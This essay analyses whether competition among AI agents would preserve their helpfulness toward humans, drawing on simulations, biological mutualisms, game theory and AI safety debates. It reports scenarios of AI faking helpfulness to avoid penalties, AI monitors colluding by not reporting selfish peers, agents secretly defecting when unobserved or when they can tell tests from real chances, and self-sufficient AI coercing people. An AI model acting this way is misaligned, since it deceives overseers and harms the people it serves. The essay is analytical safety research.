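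In one run, five shocks during the first human generation held AI back, and the aligned share passed 32 per cent by the fourth generation. In another run with identical settings, only one shock struck during the first generation, and the human population fell towards zero. Humans prevailed within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs. People do better when AI breaks down more often, which is an uncomfortable result because the companies that build AI are working to make it more reliable.

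The 52 per cent comes from one set of made-up values, so it isn't a forecast. To test how much the values matter, Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations at random from wide ranges, with no ordinary rewards and no self-repair. The aligned share was high enough for people in only 2.4 per cent of these combinations. That rose to 36.4 per cent when they added rewards worth a fifth of an instance's normal earnings. It rose to 99.7 per cent when they instead made shocks more frequent, targeting more accurate and human needs smaller, and made helping require fewer resources, all at once. These percentages aren't probabilities either, but they show that several conditions have to be favourable together.

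Human population growth is also a poor measure of how well AI treats people. Birth rates have fallen in many countries as people became richer and healthier. People might choose to have fewer children even if AI served them devotedly, and their population might grow even if AI kept them in misery.

### Control, and what remains after it

People can also restrict AI systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao find that penalties favour real helpfulness only within a middle range of severity. If the penalties are too weak, self-directed systems still do better. If they are very severe and people sometimes misjudge, the penalties also hit helpful systems, and systems can do better by faking helpfulness or spreading where nobody is checking. Harris's model of self-designing AIs shows a similar danger when people base rewards on appearances.

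Once people give up control, selection moves AI behaviour towards whatever the remaining incentives favour. This can happen quickly. If helping people puts fully aligned instances at a 5 per cent disadvantage each cycle, and people rescue instances at random, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation.

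The decline in aligned behaviour can also be very slow. In simulations where strict control first made nearly all behaviour aligned and people then relied on targeted rescue alone, the aligned share was still at least 87 per cent over the first human generation. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run level of between 20 and 48 per cent. AI could therefore keep behaving well for a human lifetime after the incentives for that behaviour had gone. Developers who redesign models could make them more or less aligned much faster than selection would.

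*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a simpler calculation. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and helpful variants leave a tenth of theirs to people. Monitors catch half of the variants that leave nothing. The helpful variants avoid being outcompeted only if the monitors take more than a fifth of the resources of each variant they catch, so that variants that leave nothing lose more than a tenth on average.

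Selfish AIs are harder to eliminate if the monitors are AIs drawn from the same population, because selfish monitors do not report other selfish AIs. If monitors take 40 per cent from each offender they catch, and would catch half of all offenders if every monitor were honest, selfish variants die out when they start as less than half of the population and take over when they start as more than half.

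### Partnerships that ended when the need did

Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species a mutualism, and several have failed. Mohseni gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors had mitochondria like ours. It acquired another way of doing the one job it still needed them for, and then lost them entirely. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses were to people. The United States later lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

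A partnership can also decay while both partners are still there, as clover and its root bacteria show. The bacteria, called rhizobia, supply the plant with nitrogen in exchange for carbon. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) compared soil from Michigan plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years with soil from neighbouring plots that had received none. The researchers added a little of one soil or the other to young clover plants in a greenhouse and gave the plants no fertiliser. Plants with microbes from the fertilised plots grew 55 per cent less than those with microbes from the unfertilised plots.

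Two changes each explained roughly half of the loss. The clover's main partner was only about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and genes that make rhizobia poor partners had become far more common in the root nodules. So when the plants needed the bacteria again, much of the help was gone. In the simulation where helping came back after shocks, Lo and Zhao let it return as soon as the AI population had shrunk enough, but the clover experiment gives a reason to expect a delay.

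Legumes such as clover can withhold resources from bacteria that supply too little nitrogen, much as people in the model withhold rescue. The decline may have happened because fertilised plants did this less, though Bedwell and colleagues list other possible explanations, including competition from other bacteria. The wider evidence is mixed. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes models in which extra nitrogen makes almost no difference, as long as plants can reliably punish even moderately poor partners. It also cites a field study that found little effect. Reliably punishing poor partners may therefore protect a partnership even when one side needs it less.

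Another experiment is evidence against the idea that shocks favour helping. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) paired two strains of *E. coli*, each of which supplied an amino acid the other could not make. They exposed 48 pairs to a lethal level of salt and 48 to a toxic chemical. Most populations nearly died out and then recovered, 37 with salt and 41 with the chemical. In each population that recovered, only one strain survived, and it had regained the ability to make the amino acid its partner used to supply.

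Depending on each other had made both strains more vulnerable, and becoming independent was the quickest way to fix that. In Lo and Zhao's model, shocks favour helping because they leave the rescuers unharmed. If a war or a long blackout hit people and AI together, people could offer little help, and the AI lineages that could manage alone would survive.

Dependence sometimes deepens instead, as it did for the ancestors of mitochondria. *The evolution of barriers to exploitation* explains why a parasite that can spread only to its host's offspring is unlikely to regain the ability to infect unrelated hosts, because many more mutations can destroy that ability than can restore it. AI has no comparable barrier, since engineers are trying to give it the abilities it lacks.

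A partnership can also continue because one side enjoys it. Honeyguides are African birds that lead people to bees' nests, where the people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers for *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* and found that the practice is still common there, mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle. People also still keep some horses because they like riding. But enjoyment is not the motive Butler relied on, and it saved only a fraction of the horses.

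### How much AI still needs people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself after every human had died. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not do this. They would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips and build the robots to do this work.

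The journalist Timothy B. Lee and Cotra debated how soon AI could sustain itself without people in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20.

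Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about physical work. Lee argues that a useful robot has to be cheap and easy to repair as well as clever, and that a human hand is very hard to match. He also points out that much knowledge exists only in workers' heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is so profitable, and expects general-purpose robots to handle much of the rest.

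Even if Lee is right, the incentive to help people could disappear long before AI becomes self-sufficient. In the running example, it disappears once self-repair reaches a fifth of human capacity. When Lo and Zhao set self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, selection favoured no helping at all in 95 per cent of the 400,000 random combinations. A data centre in which robots replaced failed chips might lose that incentive while still needing people to mine the copper.

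For now, the builders of AI need more skilled workers than they can find. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data centre projects are raising demand and wages for skilled trades. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) describes the same shortage, citing Kelly Services, a staffing company that earns money by filling such jobs.

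Higher wages show that these workers have bargaining power today, and Mohseni calculates how much of it could last. Suppose an AI that is indifferent to people could produce 100 units with their help and 70 without it. It will give up at most 30 per cent of its resources to keep that help. Both sides can gain from a deal if people need 20 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, but not if they need 40 per cent. The result is the same if the AI becomes ten times as productive both with and without human help, so how well it can do without people matters more here than how much it can produce.

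Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. A bargain guarantees them only what they would have if talks broke down, and that could be less than they had before AI existed. People who would lose their land or their power supply in a dispute might accept a 10 per cent share, although they need 20 and the AI could give them 30. An AI that depends completely on people could therefore still leave them worse off.

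Mohseni also shows that suppliers who can replace one another gain little from being needed, because they undercut each other until they get no more than they would have without a deal. Kelly Services recommends recruiting data centre workers from telecommunications and electricity grid companies, which would ease the shortage and probably slow the rise in wages. If AI comes to need only a few thousand people, everyone else will have nothing to withhold. Cotra worries that a hostile AI could then manage with a small group of people who worked for it willingly or under coercion.

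AI systems' current dependence on people does little to reward the systems that treat people well. An electrician who wires a data centre earns the same whether the models inside it help people or cheat them. Electricians could refuse to work for companies whose AI does harm, as dockworkers have sometimes refused to load weapons. Unless they do, their labour keeps both helpful and harmful AI lineages running, which gives the helpful ones no selective advantage.

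## From cooperative behaviour to concern

Every mechanism discussed so far gives an AI agent a reason to help people only while doing so benefits the agent or its lineage. But people often help others even when they get nothing in return. They nurse dying parents and take injured birds to the vet. If selection for cooperation that benefits the cooperator produced this kind of concern in humans, it might also produce it in AI agents. That concern could then protect people who had nothing left to offer.

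### What a trait evolved for and what its bearer wants

The function of a trait is the effect that made it spread, which can differ from the motive of whoever has the trait. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but a couple using contraception desire each other without wanting a baby. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that people do not aim to spread their genes and regularly give up chances to do so for other things they value.

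This distinction answers the cynical argument that kindness is really selfish because it evolved by helping kind people spread their genes. A mother who loves her baby wants the baby to be well. Natural selection explains why she wants this, but it does not give her a hidden selfish motive. Similarly, an AI agent could care about people for their own sake even if its lineage spread only because customers paid for agents that cared.

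But the distinction also creates a problem for optimists, because selection acts on what agents do. As long as helping customers is profitable, an agent that cares about a customer spreads no faster than one that only wants her fee, so competition does not determine which motive becomes common.

### Kindness to creatures that cannot repay it

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce points out that an adaptation can produce behaviour that is not itself adaptive. The tenderness that makes people look after babies, for example, also makes them look after puppies.

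One reply to Hendrycks is that AIs might help humans even if doing so would not be adaptive. They could learn altruism towards people while people still have something to offer, and keep it afterwards. Or they could learn altruism towards each other in a form broad enough to include people, as human altruism sometimes includes animals.

Human concern for animals is the best precedent for this hope. Animals are much weaker than we are and cannot bargain with us, yet people have passed laws against cruelty to them, and some give up meat for their sake. Kinship and reciprocity do not explain this behaviour.

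Factory farming is the obvious test. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, many of them after a life in a cage or a crowded shed. The reply is that this is not really a counterexample, because some people want to abolish factory farming, and a theory that predicts no concern for animals cannot explain them. That is correct, and it shows that concern can extend beyond those who repay it, but not that such concern decides how a powerful species treats a weaker one. Many people who hate cruelty still buy cheaper, factory-farmed chicken, and AI agents that cared about humans only as much as these people care about chickens would protect humans badly.

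Why does selection leave this unprofitable kindness in place? Suppose an agent with broad concern loses x by helping those who never repay it. A selective variant would save x by helping only useful partners. But it would have to spend s on telling useful partners from useless ones, and it would lose r if its partners trusted it less for being selective. Broad concern does better when

x < s + r

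For our ancestors, x may have been small because they rarely had a chance to help distant strangers. s may have been high because a mutation that removed sympathy for animals might also have weakened sympathy for children. For AI agents, s is probably much lower. An agent can often tell whether it is dealing with a person or an AI, and a developer can change how it treats either one with a few lines of instructions. Broad concern would then depend mostly on r, whether an agent's partners notice that it is selective and think worse of it.

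### Why it can pay not to calculate

Partners have a reason to mind if someone cooperates only out of calculation. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, quote a warning from Trivers that people who make amends for a misdeed out of calculation alone may cheat again when the calculation changes, for instance because the victim is unlikely to survive.

The economist Robert Frank built a theory of emotions on a similar idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that love works as a visible commitment, because someone in love will not leave when a richer suitor appears, so it is safe to build a life with them. Critics objected that people could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming only that people cannot hide it when they weigh what they would lose by helping.

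In the envelope game, a helper and a partner meet repeatedly, with a chance *w* of another round each time. In every round, the helper can earn a payoff of *a* by helping, and she receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would get by defecting instead. That amount is small (*t₁*) with probability *p* and large (*t₂*) otherwise. She can look inside before deciding whether to help. Her partner sees whether she looked and whether she helped, then decides whether to continue.

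If the partner leaves whenever she looks, helping without looking pays when

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × t₁ + (1 − p) × t₂

If the partner leaves only after a defection, a helper who looks will keep helping in every round only when

a/(1 − w) ≥ t₂

The left-hand side is the value of the whole relationship to the helper. This value has to exceed only the average temptation if she never looks, but the largest temptation if she does.

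Suppose the helper earns 1 per round, the chance of another round (w) is 0.9, and the envelope contains a temptation of 2 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise. The relationship is worth 10 to her and the average temptation is 6.8, so she gains more by helping without looking than by defecting. If she looked, she would help for about nine rounds and then defect for the 50. If her partner gains 1 each time she helps and loses 20 when she defects, he would do better to avoid a helper who looks from the start.

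Hoffman and colleagues also simulated selection, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of a. Helping without looking emerged in some populations, but others ended up with only defection. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to a game without repetition, where not looking makes a player more attractive as a partner.

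These models give the best theoretical reason to expect competition to produce something like concern, because the helper keeps helping even when she loses more by it than she will get back. But she need not care about her partner, since an agent with a fixed rule against checking how much it would lose by helping would do equally well.

Hoffman and colleagues infer from their model that a single temptation should not make people fall out of love, but that a permanent change might, such as one partner becoming unexpectedly successful. In the example, if the helper's earnings fall from 1 to 0.5 a round, the relationship is worth 5, which is less than the average temptation of 6.8, so selection no longer favours helping without looking. People face a similarly permanent loss of usefulness as AI agents become more capable.

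### Preferences that partners can see

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a more general way to study motives. In their approach, preferences determine how people behave, behaviour determines their payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys the models that followed. The results of these models depend heavily on whether players can see each other's preferences.

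Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Self-interested players all defect and get 1 each. Now suppose a tenth of the population prefers to cooperate with others who share this preference, and can recognise them. They get 2 from each other and 1 from everyone else, or 1.1 on average, so their preference spreads. If they could not recognise each other and cooperated with everyone, they would average 0.2 while the self-interested players averaged 1.3.

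Alger and Weibull find that this pattern is general. In a large population whose members meet at random, pure self-interest is stable when members can't see each other's preferences, but unstable in virtually every game when they can.

Visible altruism can succeed even among selfish players. In a model by Helmut Bester and Güth, two players choose how much effort to make, x and y, and the first player's payoff is

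(k − x)x + sxy

Here k is a positive constant, and s measures how much each player's effort adds to the value of the other's. When s is positive, as it might be for two people hunting big game together, selection favours players who give their partner's payoff a weight of s/2 and their own a weight of 1 − s/2. Such an altruist works harder than its own interest would suggest, and its partner sees this and works harder too. If k = 1 and s = 0.5, two selfish players get about 0.444 each, while an altruist paired with a selfish player gets about 0.446 and the selfish partner gets about 0.465. When s is negative, as it might be for people gathering the same scarce berries, selection favours spite.

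The altruists in this model have real concern, since they give weight to another's payoff for its own sake. But their concern spreads only because it changes what the partner does in a way that benefits the altruist. If nothing a person did could affect an AI agent's payoff, selection would favour a self-interested agent even if everyone could see its motives perfectly.

AI agents probably also have to see each other's motives reliably. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) covers cases where players see each other's preferences only some of the time. When preferences are visible, stable outcomes have to be efficient, meaning that players who all act the same way could not do better by all switching to another. When preferences are hidden, the outcomes are those that self-interested players would reach. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023)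 describes this second result as still holding when preferences are almost hidden. Seeing an AI agent's motives only occasionally may therefore have no effect.

Moral preferences can survive without being visible if like tends to meet like. In a model of their own, Alger and Weibull find that selection favours players who partly ask what would happen if their partner acted as they do. If π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when the partner does y, such a player maximises

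(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Selection sets κ equal to the extra chance that carriers of a rare trait will meet each other. In the donation game, a player with this κ helps when κb > c, which is Hamilton's rule again. Like relatedness, κ could be close to 1 among copies of an AI, but it would be 0 in dealings with humans, so the player would act towards them out of self-interest. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* thinks human niceness is mainly explained by similar individuals meeting more often, because genes spread locally and neighbours tend to behave alike. The commenter doubts that this would carry over to powerful AIs, which did not evolve alongside us.

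In Wang and Wu's model, players choose their partners. Wang and Wu find that when preferences are hidden, "parochial efficient" types have a lasting advantage. These types value only their dealings with their own kind and try to make those dealings as productive as possible. The Bayesian Reciprocator was parochial too. If competition produces this kind of concern in AI agents, those agents may be devoted to each other and give no weight to humans.

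### Whether people could see an AI's motives

Suppose the helper in the envelope game is an AI agent that secretly looks every time and defects only for the 50. If its human partner never notices the looking, the agent earns about 31 in total, compared with 10 for an agent that does not look. If the partner notices with probability k in each round and then leaves, the agent still does better by looking unless k is about a half or more.

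People have some cues for judging each other's motives. Deliberation slows their reactions and widens their pupils, and Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that people cannot fake the emotions related to love. An AI agent has no pupils, and its replies may be slow only because of server load. It can also write like a devoted friend whatever its motives, because it has learned from so much human writing.

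On the other hand, people can examine AI agents in ways they could never examine a friend. A tester can put thousands of copies through the same temptation and record which files each one opens. A developer can also withhold information about what an agent could gain by defecting, which is equivalent to sealing the envelope. These methods could raise k well above a half for the temptations that testers think of. They would work less well if the agent could tell a test from a real opportunity, or could find the missing information itself.

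Better inspection could also make concern unnecessary. If people could inspect an agent well enough to confirm that it cared about them, they could probably confirm that it would keep a particular contract. An agent without concern could then win their business by proving that it would keep the contract, much as two programs can cooperate after reading each other's code.

### Is niceness unnatural?

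The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar point in his 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural*. He argues that kindness helped our ancestors in ways such as winning allies, and that other traits could bring the same benefits. He is responding to people who think that an AI trained among other agents may come to care about them, as humans do. One piece of evidence for their view is that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because people can spot someone who wants a deal but does not care about them. Soares replies that a history of honesty might be enough without kindness, or a mind that others can read, or an immediate merger with potential allies.

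He also argues that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice. Empathy may depend on one such detail. If people model other minds with the same machinery they use for their own, imagining another person's pain can hurt. An AI with a different architecture might predict our pain accurately without being troubled by it.

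Soares's last argument is that an AI's kindness might not survive reflection. An AI might notice that it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by being kind to everyone or by abandoning kindness, and small differences in how it reasons could determine which it does.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, one commenter suggests that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural", since niceness occurs often and reliably in nature. Another agrees that it would be hopeless to repeat the evolutionary pressures that made humans nice, but considers it unnecessary because developers could work out how human social instincts function and build something that does the same job. This commenter also thinks an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would avoid changes to itself that it expected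 to destroy that value.

The last reply is a good answer to the argument about reflection, although the agent would have to acquire the value firmly before it began revising itself. One of Soares's own examples supports this reply. He imagines someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and who eventually stops after thinking it over. The reply about design is also reasonable, but it gives up the argument from competition because it relies on developers to build kindness deliberately rather than on rivalry between AIs to produce it.

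Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that AI may well be at least somewhat nice, as humans are somewhat nice to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"*, a LessWrong post, describes his dispute with Soares as unresolved. Even slight concern could be enough if an AI gave up almost nothing by sparing people. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that could use all of it would lose very little by leaving us our sunlight. But an AI still confined to Earth would give up far more, because people occupy much of the best land and use much of the available power. Slight concern might therefore not be enough to protect people at that earlier stage, when they would first need it.

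### Whether reason or wealth widens concern

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people have steadily extended their compassion, from family and tribe to other nations and races. If reasoning drives this expansion, then AIs that reason better than we do might extend it further. Hendrycks replies that we could rely on this only if three things were true:

- Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which.
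- The true ones are good for humans when AIs act on them.
- AIs that know what is moral will choose to do it.

Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51 per cent confident that all three are true.

Hendrycks shows how the second premise could fail even if the AIs were sincere. A utilitarian AI, which wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, might replace humans with AIs that need less space and energy to enjoy themselves. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to kill us or lie to us, yet not care whether our lives went well. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to design a society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Hendrycks notes that people who try this rarely consider that they might be a cow, and AIs might overlook humans in the same way.

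The expansion of the moral circle is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the people it came to include could strike, vote or fight, so bargaining power may explain part of their inclusion. Animals can do none of these things and are still mostly excluded.

Wealth is another possible cause. Vallstrom (2024) argues that wider cooperation becomes more adaptive as material safety and wealth increase, for AIs as well as for humans. Extra resources benefit a rich agent less, so it has less to gain by taking them from others. He suggests that this could also explain why no aliens have colonised the galaxy.

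The argument is plausible for an agent that wants to be comfortable, because someone with a hundred loaves of bread gets little from one more. But a lineage that turns electricity into copies may get as much from the thousandth unit as from the first, and ecosystem selection favours the lineages that make the most copies. Abundance would not last long among such lineages either. A population that doubled every month would use up a thousandfold surplus in ten months. Vallstrom notes that exponential growth cannot continue forever because everything takes up space, but a population that has run out of space is no longer living in abundance. He also expects that old societies might give way to super-AIs because the super-AIs would be fitter.

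Abundance would help people more if something limited the copying of AI agents. The agents might then have resources to spare, and those with some concern for humans could act on it without falling behind their competitors.

### The dispositions that models start with

Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful. If this gives them some concern for people, competition would only have to leave it in place, as Hall hoped it would.

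The behaviour that models inherit is not all cooperative, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which Fontana and colleagues had older models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than humans, but Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents that received no instructions about how to behave showed both cooperation and aggression. Attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of their actions when they had to compete to survive, but stopped entirely when every agent survived and they had to compete for mates instead. The form of competition can therefore determine which inherited behaviour appears, even before selection has changed the models.

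The most direct evidence on whether agents that start out cooperative stay that way comes from Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained several open-source models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. They rewarded each agent only for its own score. The agents played three games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that models would not recognise it from their training data. In the other two, players divided items between them, with or without exchanging messages first.

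In all three games, the agents' average scores fell to the level that greedy players get, although nobody had told the agents to be greedy. Agents trained this way also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a more cooperative model that the researchers left unchanged. The experiment trained individual models rather than selecting among lineages, but companies competing on results would have a reason to train their agents similarly.

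Piche and colleagues then trained agents with a different method, Advantage Alignment. It reinforces actions that benefit the other player when the agent has recently been doing well, and discourages them when the agent has been doing badly. The resulting agents cooperated, punished greedy players and achieved higher joint scores. Training can therefore preserve cooperation as well as destroy it, but these agents cooperated in exchange for a return. That gives no reason to expect them to be kind to a player who cannot affect their scores. The method also needs information about both players' rewards during training, which rival companies might not share.

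Selection can also undermine cooperation without retraining any model. Huynh and colleagues compared groups of models chosen by payoff with groups of models chosen at random. When failure carried a 90 per cent risk of losing everything, the groups chosen by payoff reached the shared target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for the random groups. This comparison used a population of one group, in which the lowest contributor has the advantage. In populations as small as seven or eight agents, the fair contributor had the advantage instead.

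Concern could also disappear without anyone selecting against it, as accuracy did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated token market. If caring about people made an agent slower or more likely to refuse profitable work, selection for speed or profit could remove that concern. El and Zou's models became more deceptive when trained for approval, even when instructed to stay truthful, so instructing agents to be kind might not prevent this.

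How long inherited concern would last depends on how much it slows a lineage's growth. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a framework for measuring the growth a lineage loses when it departs from the behaviour selection favours. As a simple illustration, suppose that 99 out of 100 agents start out caring about people, and that this concern slows a lineage's growth by a fixed percentage in each three-month cycle.

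| Growth lost per cycle by caring | Time until half the agents no longer care |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 years |
| 1% | 114 years |
| 0% | never |

Raising the share of agents that care at first helps less than lowering the cost of caring. If 999 agents in 1,000 cared at first, the 11 years would become about 16, whereas cutting the cost from 10 to 1 per cent would add a century. These times assume that developers don't change the models' values. If people's payments covered the cost of caring, the last row of the table would apply, even if competition could never have produced the concern.
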